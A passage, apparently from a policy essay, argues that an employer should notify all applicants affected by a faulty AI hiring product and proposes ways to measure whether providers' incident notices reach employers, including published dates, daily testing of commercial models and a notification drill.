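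The employer should write to all 70 people, not just the 18. The letter should include the dates of the fault, its effect on foreign diplomas, the result of the new review and instructions for challenging that result. This could lead to discrimination claims, but the other 52 people have as much reason as the first applicant to question a rejection from a faulty product, and the recruiter may have made mistakes too. People who never hear about the fault may also miss the deadline for bringing a claim.

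### How to find out whether notice works

The Partnership on AI's review found that providers publish little about incidents, and there appear to be no public figures on how often warnings reach the employers that need them. Anthropic's two accounts contain most of the dates needed to measure delay. If every provider published when each fault began and when it found the fault, told customers and fixed it, buyers could compare providers' delays. Vendors should publish the same dates for their own products, because a provider's prompt warning helps an employer little if the vendor takes a month to pass it on.

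Researchers could check those announcements independently by sending the same requests to the main commercial models every day for a year, noting each lasting change in the answers, and counting how many the provider had announced. A high proportion would be good evidence that providers tell deployers about updates, though not about intermittent faults.

A drill would test the rest of the chain. The model provider would choose a past date, pretend its model had been faulty that day, and send a warning to its vendors. Each employer would then have two working days to list the decisions the product had made using that model. The results should show how many employers received the warning, how long it took to arrive, and how many produced a complete list when checked against the vendor's logs. If most employers received the warning but couldn't produce the list, they would need better decision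 records more than faster notice.
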